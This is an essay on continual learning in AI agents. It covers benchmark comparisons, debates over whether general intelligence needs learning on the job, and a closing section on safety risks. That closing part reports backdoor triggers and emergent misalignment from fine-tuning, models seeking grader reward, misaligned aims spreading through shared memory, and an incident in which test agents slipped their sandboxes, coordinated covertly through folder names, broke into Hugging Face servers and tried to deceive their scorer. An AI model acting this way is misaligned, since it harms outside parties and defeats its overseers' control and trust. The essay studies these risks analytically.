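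The researchers trained the model in stages and tested it on every stage after each one. They measured forgetting by how much accuracy on earlier stages had changed by the end. To see whether earlier training helped with later stages, they compared the model's accuracy on a stage just before training on it with the original model's accuracy on that stage. For example, if the original model gets 30% of biology questions right, and gets 35% right after training only on finance, the finance training has helped by 5 percentage points.

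The experiments covered four kinds of change. The first was a change of subject, from tool use to finance and then biology. GEPA learned finance fastest, improving by almost 40%, but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE showed a milder version of the same pattern. SDFT learned more gradually and was the only method to finish at or above the original model's accuracy in all three subjects.

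To test learning of changing facts, the researchers used monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. The model had to learn the facts that changed while retaining those that didn't, and was scored with F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, at 0.24, but its score on the stable ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on stable facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO's score on changed facts rose by 6.2 percentage points at its best stage, the largest gain of any method that updates weights, without a loss on stable facts.

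The paper concludes that online RL is the most effective method for updating knowledge. That is fair if old and new facts both matter, but GEPA learned more of the new ones, and GRPO's average improvement was only 1.6 points. SDFT's poor result also depends on how the researchers adapted it. They used the model's previous version as the teacher, and that version still contains the outdated information. In Shenfeld and colleagues' original method, which learned new facts well, the teacher is given the new material.

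The third kind of change was slow and noisy. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. GRPO got worse on both past and future years. A report may give good reasons to expect a fall, but if the whole market happens to rise that month, RL rewards the attempts that ignored those reasons. GEPA and ACE also did badly on future years, because they added generic financial advice or rules that fitted the past. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, but the later figures rest on less data because fewer future years remained for testing at each stage.

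In the last test, the agent's own actions changed the situation, as when it had to create an email label, rename it and apply it to a message. On chains of three steps, ACE raised the success rate of a larger, 32-billion-weight model from 32.4% to 46.5%, and SFT raised that of the 8-billion-weight model from zero to 40%. On chains of ten, the model trained with SFT reached only 6.7%. SFT used successful examples from a stronger agent, so its results are stronger evidence that a model can learn from another agent's successes than that it can learn from its own mistakes.

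No method did best in all four settings. A company could keep frequently changing facts in notes and use careful weight updates for skills, but it would need to know which kind of change it faced. The ranking might also differ for larger models, or for models that reason at length before answering, which Qwen3-8B did not do here. The gains from *CLaaS* and "Learning on the Job" also came on particular tasks where a program could score each attempt.

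### From tests to real organisations

The tests are short compared with a job. Ten plays of *Earthborne Rangers* would take a person 20 to 40 hours. In a side experiment that allowed an hour for each task, Qin and colleagues' longest sequences lasted at most five hours. An employee might take months to learn which customers pay late, whom to ask about an old contract and which written rules aren't followed in practice. No published test covers that much experience, so the current results can't show whether an agent's improvement would continue, level off or reverse as its notes accumulated.

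Feedback in an organisation is also slower and harder to interpret. A database returns an error within seconds, while a badly worded contract may cause no trouble for two years, and the client may then blame something else. GRPO's difficulties with share prices suggest that poor feedback can impair learning in the weights, and a wrong lesson in a notes file could do similar damage. *Continual Learning Exam* has realistic files and simulated office software, but its graders check every assignment immediately against a prepared list.

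A company could measure how much an agent learns from doing the company's work by randomly assigning comparable requests to two copies of the agent, one with its accumulated memory and one without. This would be more informative than tracking the agent's success rate over time, which could also rise because the company improved the instructions or switched to a better model.

Coverage of the newest models is patchy. *Continual Learning Bench* reports results only up to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and *Continual AutoResearch* goes up to Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. As of early December 2026, no learning gains appear to be public for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Outside researchers can't update the weights of these closed models, so independent comparisons between using notes and updating weights still depend on open and usually much smaller models.

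## Whether general intelligence requires learning on the job

Current agents improve only modestly with experience, and some researchers think this keeps them from being generally intelligent. According to Transformer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning was a "huge huge problem" and a major obstacle to general intelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested that the problem might be easier than it seems. They disagree partly about what AI systems can do, but whether general intelligence requires learning on the job also depends on what "general intelligence" means.

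### What the definitions settle

Some definitions look only at what a system can do. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They measure it as

intelligence of π = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum covers every computable environment μ. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 12 bits long has a quarter of that.

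An agent can't score well on this measure if it ignores experience. Suppose one environment rewards only the left button, an equally simple one rewards only the right button, and the agent gets 100 presses in each. An agent that always presses left scores 1 in the first and 0 in the second, an average of 0.5. An agent that tries the left button once and switches if nothing happens scores 1 and 0.99, and it can do this by following a fixed rule. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, also uses a fixed rule to turn its history into an action. So this definition requires learning but doesn't specify whether the learning has to change the weights.

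In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet objects to measuring skill alone, because a developer can raise a system's skill with enough training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. If two programs reach the same score on a new kind of puzzle, one after five examples and the other after five million, the first is more intelligent. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* reports that some people more or less equate intelligence with sample efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from a given amount of experience. A teenager learns to drive in less than 100 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars have logged millions.

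On Chollet's definition, a system that can't acquire skills isn't intelligent, however much knowledge it contains. But a frozen model can acquire a skill in its context, and Chollet's ARC puzzles test something similar, since the solver has to apply a rule after seeing a few examples of it. The definition also doesn't say how long a skill must last, although forgetting is inefficient. A model that needs 20 examples to learn a task and loses the skill every night will need 5,000 examples over 250 working days, while a model that retains the skill will need only 20.

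*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities, each worth 10 points. One is long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information, and GPT-5 scored zero on it. A system without this ability can score at most 90 points, so it can't be an AGI under this definition. The paper treats a very long context as a workaround that hides the gap.

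If general intelligence is defined to include lasting memory, then lasting memory is necessary for it, but the definition can't show that any other ability depends on lasting memory. The more interesting claim is that a system with frozen weights couldn't do some things that any generally intelligent system can do.

### The argument from work

Patel's 2025 argument came from trying to use language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. The models did these tasks moderately well but didn't get better at them. When Patel rewrote an essay's first few paragraphs, the model's suggestions for the next one improved, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended. Patel's human editors had become very good by noticing many small things over time. At the time, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person.

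*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, adds a reason why more training before release might not be enough. Developers can improve a model at coding by having a thousand copies attempt the same task from the same starting point. They can't do this with a court case or an election. Patel's examples are Lyndon Johnson's 1948 Senate race in Texas and the founding of SpaceX in 2002. The result of such work may take months or years to arrive, and nobody can repeat the attempt with one decision changed to see whether it mattered.

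The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A generally intelligent system must be able to do jobs that depend on knowledge found only in the work itself, such as how a particular organisation fits together.
2. That knowledge is scarce and differs from job to job, so a developer can't train it into the model before release.
3. The system can't keep it all in its context.
4. Therefore, its weights must change on the job.

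The conclusion is also harder to act on because the knowledge is scarce. Patel points out that gradient steps need far more data than in-context learning does, so one employee's experience might be too little to train on. He suggests self-distillation as one solution and, more speculatively, "dreaming", in which a model builds a simulation of its work and practises there. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, would probably beat a human novice at an Atari game after each had played for two hours, because it also practises dozens of imagined steps for every real one. But an office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

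### Whether a job has to be learned by doing it

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, doubts that AI needs to learn a job the way people do. Transformer quotes Lambert's prediction that continued scaling will produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it". In Lambert's view, companies simply have not yet given models the information their employees have. People learn by doing partly because they read slowly. A new employee would need weeks to read 500,000 tokens of old emails and reports, but a model can read them in minutes.

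This reply works for anything that someone at the company already knows and can write down. It doesn't work for information that nobody has yet, such as whether a new client will accept a higher price. As with Feldbaum's crane, someone has to act to find out. So the first step of the argument is right that some jobs require learning from one's own actions. But the client's answer fits in a one-line note, so this is no reason to change the weights.

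Another objection is that other weaknesses may matter more at present. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, that models are held back by areas where they have worse judgement or can't check themselves well enough. These weaknesses would also affect learning. If a coding agent can't tell whether its repairs work, it will learn a lot of wrong lessons in six months on the job. Better judgement might therefore have to come first. So a model's poor performance in a job isn't in itself evidence that it needs to learn there, although learning on the job may still be necessary.

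The second step assumes that developers have to supply the knowledge itself, but AI laboratories are trying to supply the ability to acquire it. According to Patel, they are betting that training models on millions of tasks with checkable results, in thousands of varied environments, will enable the models to work through almost any unfamiliar problem within a session. This training is extremely inefficient, but the developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Duan and colleagues used a similar approach to train small networks to solve new bandit problems without changing their weights.

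As Patel says, it is an open empirical question whether the same method would produce a model that could run an election campaign. No one can train a model in advance on the facts of every future job, but that doesn't mean the model has to learn those facts slowly.

### Whether context and notes are enough

Amodei has suggested that longer contexts might be enough. If a model could keep six months of work in its context, it could learn the job with no risk of forgetting its earlier training. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* criticises Amodei's view, which it describes as applying even to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a huge number of highly capable AI systems working together.

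The obvious difficulty is memory, since by Patel's cache arithmetic, six months of raw experience would take a very large amount of it to store. O'Neill and Partridge (2026), in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*, call current models "amnesiacs" and conclude that information has to move from the context into the weights. They work for Baseten, which runs and trains models for customers, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. They also argue that continual learning takes more resources as a model becomes more general. If so, specialised models may get it first, and a system could learn on the job without being generally intelligent.

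But a model doesn't have to keep everything. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes that after each task, the model write a few short memories that stay in its context permanently, such as "This company prefers me to communicate in German". It would put the details in documentation on disk and look them up when needed. The essay assumes a context of one million tokens, with half reserved for the current task. It estimates that ten tasks a day, with 1,000 tokens of memories each, would fill the other half in 50 days. At 1,000 tokens a day in total, filling it would take 500 days.

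Six months contain about 130 working days, so an agent would need 1.3 million tokens at the higher rate but only 130,000 at the lower one. The method's success therefore depends heavily on how well the model chooses what to write down. This choice is difficult because the model has to guess what a fresh copy of itself won't know. The essay suggests training this ability directly. One copy would do a task and write notes, other copies would use the notes on similar and unrelated tasks, and the reward would depend on how well they all did, with a penalty for long notes. The essay presents this as an untested sketch and warns that such training might produce notes too dense for people to read.

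When the developer releases a better model, the new model can inherit the old one's notes and shorten them. The essay accepts that real gains in intelligence would come only with these releases. It argues that people aren't so different, since their knowledge keeps growing in adulthood while their ability to reason about new problems declines.

The third step of the argument is weak for knowledge that people can put into words. This probably includes most of what an employee learns about customers, old contracts and unwritten rules, and an agent doesn't need all of it at once. The step is more convincing for skills and for ideas the model doesn't yet understand.

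### Inventing a new field

Byrnes argues that notes would fail for new ideas even if the context were long enough to hold them. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes imagines sealing a group of geniuses in a data centre for 100 years with only a virtual world to live in. When we reopened it, we would find new sciences and schools of philosophy, developed without outside help. People have already done something like this, since nobody taught humanity language or mathematics. Byrnes thinks language models with frozen weights couldn't do the same, because they couldn't understand or build on a field wildly different from anything in their training data.

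The reason is that only a limited number of steps of thought fit into one forward pass. Each layer of a transformer can use only the results of the layers below it. In linear algebra, for example, understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. If the weights contain none of these ideas, the lower layers have to work out what a matrix is before higher layers can use the result. The next forward pass starts again at the bottom layer with the same weights.

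One commenter thinks a model could get around the limit by writing explanations for itself. When the model writes a token and reads it back, its bottom layer can use a result from its top layer, so a long answer can contain many more steps than a single pass. Reinforcement learning might also teach the model to write explanations that its lower layers can use quickly. Byrnes answers that a textbook already contains good explanations, and that if the model can't make sense of the book in one pass, its own notes will be just as hard to understand.

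They agree on how a transformer works but not on whether any text could make a difficult new idea easy enough for one to use. Gibson and colleagues showed that frozen networks can learn unfamiliar patterns from context, but those patterns had only ten states and were far simpler than linear algebra. Byrnes accepts that a model might match what the sealed geniuses could do in a minute, but the disagreement is about learning that builds on itself for years.

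Even if Byrnes is right, the weights may not have to change during deployment. AI systems in a sealed data centre could work for a year, train a successor on what they had written, and let it continue, with each model's weights frozen while it was in use. Byrnes leaves open whether such a loop would work, and says that if it did, the learning would come from the program running the gradient steps. So the thought experiment supports the view that weights must change at some point, but periodic retraining might be enough.

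Inventing fields is also a very demanding test of general intelligence. Hardly anyone has founded a science, yet we still consider everyone else generally intelligent. A fairer test is whether a system can learn a field that is new to it, as students do all the time. Byrnes's argument applies to this test too, but Byrnes warns against concluding from it that language models can't reach superintelligence.

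### The patient H.M.

A medical case suggests that someone can be intelligent without forming lasting new memories of facts and events. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, from a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy, known in research as H.M. Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner described the results in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (1957). H.M. could still reason and hold a conversation, and his IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation. But he forgot new events almost as soon as his attention moved on, and he learned very few new facts for the rest of his life.

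*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares a language model to a person with anterograde amnesia, because the model loses everything it learned in context when a conversation ends. Test results suggest that H.M., who developed this condition after an operation, kept his general intelligence and not just his knowledge. If so, a system can be generally intelligent without storing new facts and events.

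The case doesn't show that intelligence can *develop* without lasting learning, since H.M. had already been learning for 27 years. A language model's training corresponds to those years. H.M.'s brain could also still acquire some skills. In the early 1960s Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He got much better over three days, although he never remembered having done it before. An agent with a notes file can do the reverse, recording its practice without its weights acquiring the skill. H.M. is therefore a counterexample to the claim that general intelligence requires new memories of facts and events, but not to the claim that it requires some change in the brain or the weights.

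H.M.'s working life supports a narrower version of Patel's argument: a person or an AI system can be generally intelligent and still be unsuited to most jobs. H.M. later did simple work at a rehabilitation centre, such as mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard displays. After six months, he couldn't describe the place or the job. He could never have learned which clients paid late, however well he reasoned.

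An AI agent has some advantages over H.M. Software can give a model the right notes at the start of every session, and the model can read hundreds of pages before it begins. Transformer compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero has amnesia and tattoos clues on his body. The hero can use his clues only because he already understands them, so the comparison doesn't answer Byrnes's objection.

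### A model trained only on old texts

Researchers could test that objection by adapting a proposal from *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. Patel (2026) suggests measuring AI progress by how quickly a system trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. That would test discovery, but researchers could instead put modern textbooks in such a model's context and see whether it could use the new ideas in them. Talkie, a language model trained on old texts, is a possible starting point.

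The researchers would need at least three copies of the model. One would get no new material, one would have the textbooks in its context and plenty of time to write notes, and one would have its weights trained on the same books. All three would then try problems that the books don't answer directly. If they solved 2%, 10% and 60% of the problems, respectively, that would support Byrnes, since the model could evidently learn the subject in its weights but not in its context. If the second copy also solved about 60%, the context would have been enough. If all three failed, the result would show only that the model was too weak or the books too few. That is a serious risk because old texts provide much less training data than the modern internet.

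The researchers would also have to remove any modern text that had slipped into the training data, such as a recent editor's introduction to an old book. And they would have to test more than recall. The model that Shenfeld and colleagues taught about recent natural disasters already knew what floods and humanitarian aid were, so it was learning new facts using concepts it already had.

Byrnes would expect the copy with textbooks in its context to fail. Current models may well fail, since they often struggle when a context contains many unfamiliar ideas that depend on each other. But that wouldn't show that a frozen model could never succeed, since developers have hardly begun to train models for this purpose.

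### The mathematical results of 2026

In 2026 AI solved several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on the proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, which human experts have since worked through. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis itself, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. OpenAI also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium Prize problem, in 88 hours.

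In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that 20 years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have accepted results like these as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to worry about. Aaronson objects to people who respond to every such result by pointing to something else AI can't do yet. The objection fairly applies to anyone who adds continual learning to the definition of general intelligence only now that models have passed the older tests.

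The results would be most relevant here if the models' weights stayed fixed during the work, but the public accounts don't establish this. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes Alpöge guiding the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, with Claude making a crucial suggestion late in the search. It doesn't mention any training during this process. Anthropic's promise of fixed weights applies to the models it sells, but laboratories also use unreleased ones.

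The weights were not necessarily frozen. An earlier system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, changed its weights while solving problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It generated many variations of each hard problem and trained on them with reinforcement learning until it could solve the original, which took days for some problems. So 88 hours would have been enough for some training, although nothing suggests that OpenAI did any.

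If the model's weights were frozen, the results would show that a model can do research of the highest difficulty without updating its weights on the job. That would refute the claim that all expert work requires such learning. If the weights changed, the results would be evidence that weight updates help with hard problems, but not that they are necessary.

The work on the Riemann proof didn't have to fit into a single context window. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. At ten tokens a line, that is 170 million tokens, or 170 times Anthropic's largest context window. Most of the proof must have been in files while Claude worked on any one part of it. Such files are an unusually good form of memory because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, whereas a mistaken rule can remain in an ordinary notes file.

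This is also why mathematics is a poor test of Patel's argument. The definitions and most of the relevant literature are public, and the computer gives immediate and reliable feedback. A mathematician doesn't need to find out how a particular company works. The results are strong evidence of general reasoning ability, but little evidence of how well a model would do jobs where the important information is private and feedback is slow.

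They don't settle Byrnes's argument either. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who finds very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or discover profound new fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof might contain new ideas that nobody has recognised yet. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". But a proof can also be that long because it combines known ideas in many steps.

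Success at mathematics doesn't guarantee good work elsewhere. Schulman also told Patel that people are repeatedly amazed by a new model and then find that it starts to feel dumb after a month or so. For example, a research group might try such a model on its own work and find that it falls short of the standard for staff because it relies on its first attempts.

Relying on a first attempt looks more like poor judgement than a lack of local knowledge, which would fit Schulman's view. But the model may also have failed because it hadn't learned the job, since the group's employees have had time to learn what the group considers good work and the model hasn't. To separate these explanations, the group could give one copy of the model a detailed account of its standards with examples of past work, and let another learn from months of corrections. If the first copy reached the staff standard,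 documents could have supplied the missing knowledge. If neither did, the lack of learning on the job probably wasn't the main problem.

A system could prove a theorem that no mathematician had been able to prove and still do worse than an ordinary employee on a research task. Whether such a system would count as generally intelligent depends on how much weight one gives to its best and worst results.

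### Patel's shorter forecast

Patel now expects AI to match people at everything much sooner than before, but still thinks it can't learn a job properly. Earlier in 2026, Patel expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. On 13 November, Patel wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel expects AI to equal the best human experts in every field soon afterwards, by 2030 and perhaps as early as 2027.

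One reason is that AI already seems to be speeding up AI research. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent three months inside Anthropic. It concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to its use of AI. Anthropic estimated that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the researchers who used coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August.

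The other reason is models' progress in mathematics. In 2023 they couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 they were solving Millennium Prize problems. Patel thinks AI research is even better suited to the same approach, because it rewards persistence and combining known ideas more than new theory. For example, researchers already knew attention was useful before the transformer was introduced in 2017, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Laboratories also care whether a change makes training more efficient, and they can measure that.

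In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel still says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor", so Patel hasn't decided that models can do without learning on the job. Patel now expects the missing abilities to come from models that are exceptionally good at AI research. These models could make as much progress in a single year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and the resulting systems would be general in the way people are.

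This reverses a position Patel held less than a year earlier. His *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* called it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's basic ability to learn would discover how to build AGI. The new view is more plausible now that models have solved problems that people had worked on for a century or more. It also weakens the argument from work, because AI research is a job. If frozen models can do it as well as the best people, at least one demanding job doesn't require learning in the weights.

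But the forecast depends on AI research being enough like mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not. A training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and large models are expensive to test on. Choosing which experiments to run takes the judgement that Schulman thinks models lack. Continual learning may also be hard to measure in a quick test, since the important failures could appear only after months of use.

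Other forecasters disagree about how likely such rapid progress is. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game sold on Steam by the end of 2027, but gives 2040 as the median date for full automation.

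## Whether the danger lies in models that keep learning

AI systems that keep learning after deployment could be more useful, but also more dangerous. A developer can test a frozen model for dangerous abilities and harmful aims before release, but a model that keeps learning can acquire new ones after the tests. An aim here is an outcome that a model's behaviour consistently works towards, and a model is misaligned if its aims conflict with what its developers and users intend.

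It is fairly easy to see how learning after release adds risk, but much harder to show that it is the main source of danger from AI. If it were, AI would be fairly safe as long as developers kept the weights frozen, and the worst incidents so far would involve models whose weights had changed in use.

### How aims could change after release

In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Subramani and colleagues describe three ways a model's aims could change. The model could learn from data that nobody selected for safety, revise its aims by reasoning about them, or pick up aims from other copies of itself.

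Before release, a developer can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour and mix in examples of good behaviour. After release, customers supply the tasks, and the model is trained to succeed at them. People change under this kind of pressure too. A lawyer who bills by the hour may become less honest about time, and a salesperson may get better at manipulating people. Subramani and colleagues also mention an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. In learning to satisfy its user, the agent also practised deceiving a teacher.

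Reasoning could change an agent's aims through what the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematization, in which the agent comes to treat its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, a person with ordinary moral intuitions might become a utilitarian by deciding that honesty and fairness matter because they increase welfare. This process can improve the agent's values, such as by making it more concerned for animals, or lead to something monstrous, such as a plan to end suffering by killing everyone.

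An agent might start to reason about its aims because they conflict. Suppose a customer service agent has instructions to be honest and to keep customers happy, and a customer asks whether a late parcel will arrive by Friday. If it won't, the agent has to decide which instruction matters more. A change in the agent's beliefs could also lead it to reconsider its aims. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity, and argued that it is therefore incoherent to care greatly about one's own future while being indifferent to other people's. Developers may also encourage such reasoning. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why, expresses the hope that Claude will endorse its values after careful reflection.

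An agent with a memory can save its conclusions about its aims, and other agents that share the memory will start from those conclusions. This part of the argument is speculative, because an agent can think hard about how to do a task without asking whether the task is worth doing. Subramani and colleagues reply that planning involves asking whether each intermediate goal is worth pursuing, and that this questioning may extend to the main goals. They acknowledge that several researchers disagree about what would trigger a change of values.

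Aims can already spread between copies of a model with human help. Some chatbot characters, known as "spiral personas", have persuaded users to post text online that brings out the same character in other people's chats. Shared memories or weight updates would let aims spread without human help. Alex Mallen, a safety researcher, argues that this spread favours dangerous aims. An agent that seeks lasting influence has a reason to influence later copies, unlike one that only works towards finishing a spreadsheet, so its aims are more likely to end up in the notes that later copies read.

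When sessions share a memory, a small difference in how easily a harmful aim spreads could determine whether it dies out or keeps spreading. Suppose such an aim arises by chance in ten sessions, and each affected session leaves a note that 20 later sessions read. If 3% of readers adopt the aim, each case leads to 0.6 new ones on average, and the spread stops after about 10/(1 − 0.6) = 25 cases in total. If 8% adopt it, each case leads to 1.6 new ones, and the tenth round alone adds about 10 × 1.6¹⁰ ≈ 1,100. Without a shared memory, there would be only the original ten cases. With shared weights, a single bad update could reach every session at once.

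A model that keeps learning could acquire abilities as well as aims. Some developers remove dangerous material, such as instructions for making weapons, from the training data. A frozen model may still find that material online, but it can take in and combine only a limited amount within one context. A model that learns in use could study the subject for months. The developer could filter the material it learns from, but a malicious user could supply dangerous material in small pieces, which are harder to recognise than a complete data set uploaded for fine-tuning.

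### Evidence from retraining

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known example of an AI system that the public supposedly taught to behave badly. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because it posted racist and abusive messages. Many of the worst came from a feature that made Tay repeat whatever a user told it to, which required no learning. Others were Tay's own replies. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft's Peter Lee apologised and blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability, but did not explain which parts of Tay, if any, had changed in response to users. The episode is therefore good evidence that strangers will try to corrupt a public chatbot, but it provides little evidence about how such attempts affect a model's weights.

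Experiments with fine-tuning provide better evidence. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on just ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, and it then complied with most harmful requests. They also fine-tuned models on Alpaca, a standard collection of ordinary instructions and answers, without trying to make them less safe. The share of harmful requests that led to harmful answers still rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for a version of Llama 2. The increase looks like ordinary forgetting, since Joshi and colleagues also found that refusing harmful requests was among the abilities that suffered most from further training.

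Training can also introduce bad behaviour that is not in the data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user about them. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no misaligned answers. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for the flawed code for a security class. The model therefore seems to have learned the bad intention implied by the examples, as well as the habit of writing flawed code.

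A coding model that learns from its users could encounter similar data, because users often accept code without noticing its flaws. But most of its other examples would be sound, whereas all 6,000 in the experiment were flawed. The effect was also weaker with only 500 different examples. The result is a reason to check live training data carefully, but it doesn't show that a few bad examples would corrupt a model.

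Reinforcement learning (RL) carries a different risk. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied checkpoints from successive stages of an RL run on OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They taught each checkpoint that its grader rewarded one behavior and that its users or developers preferred another. Later checkpoints more often chose the behavior they had been taught the grader rewarded. If a company trains a model on users' reactions, those reactions become the grader, and Cursor's Composer has already learned to exploit such a grader in two ways. People may not always start the training, either. In September 2026 the security company Irregular reported on agents that retrained their own models.

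These experiments support the worry about live updates, which use the same training methods on less carefully chosen data. However, the researchers finished training each model before testing it, as developers do before a release, so the faults they found can also exist in a model that never changes again.

### Harm from models that don't change

Freezing a model preserves whatever aims training gave it, including any that the tests missed. Betley and colleagues trained another model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a tag with the word "deployment" in it. Without the tag, fewer than 0.1% of its answers to the unrelated questions were misaligned, but with the tag many were. A developer who didn't know about the tag could test this model, approve it and freeze it without noticing the fault.

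A frozen model can also do a lot of damage in one session. An agent with permission to change a company's database can delete it in its first session, even if the agent keeps no memory of that session.

A model's behaviour can also change across many sessions while its weights stay the same. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, calls this the most plausible way for current models to become consistently misaligned, though still quite unlikely. An AI might develop a harmful aim only when it gets an unusually ambitious task in the real world, so the aim would never appear in testing. It could then spread the aim by leaving text in a codebase that other agents read. An agent that broke into its developer's systems could also edit other agents' instructions or memories, or tamper with the software that runs the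 model.

This might take less skill than hiding an aim throughout training and testing, because the aim wouldn't exist yet at those stages. According to Redwood Research, the risk will grow as agents get better at planning and stealth, and continual learning would give them more ways to spread an aim. Of the company risk reports the post examines, only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos explicitly discusses this kind of spread.

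The post's main example is Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X for a period in July 2025. xAI blamed a change to the instructions around the model, not the model itself. xAI said the change made Grok more likely to imitate the posts it was reading. Grok's failure resembled Tay's, but xAI's explanation makes it clearer that such a failure can happen without any change to the weights.

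Bad practices have also spread between agents in a controlled setting. For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that could run commands on a live system, making some harmless requests and others meant to cause trouble. The eleven case studies include agents that obeyed people who had no authority over them, took destructive actions and passed unsafe practices on to each other.

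### The break-in at Hugging Face

A much larger case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a separate sandbox meant to keep it away from the other agents and the internet. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research scientist later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

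Many of the tasks were impossible, because the specified flaw gave no access to the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among these. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of them found that it could create folders in Artifactory, a store of software packages that all the agents used, and it wrote a request for help as a folder name. Other agents found the request and answered in the same way. By 13 July, they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

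Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. Most of those that joined the attack were trying to learn more about the scorer so that they could deceive it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they had obtained the flags, so they could have got full marks just by submitting them.

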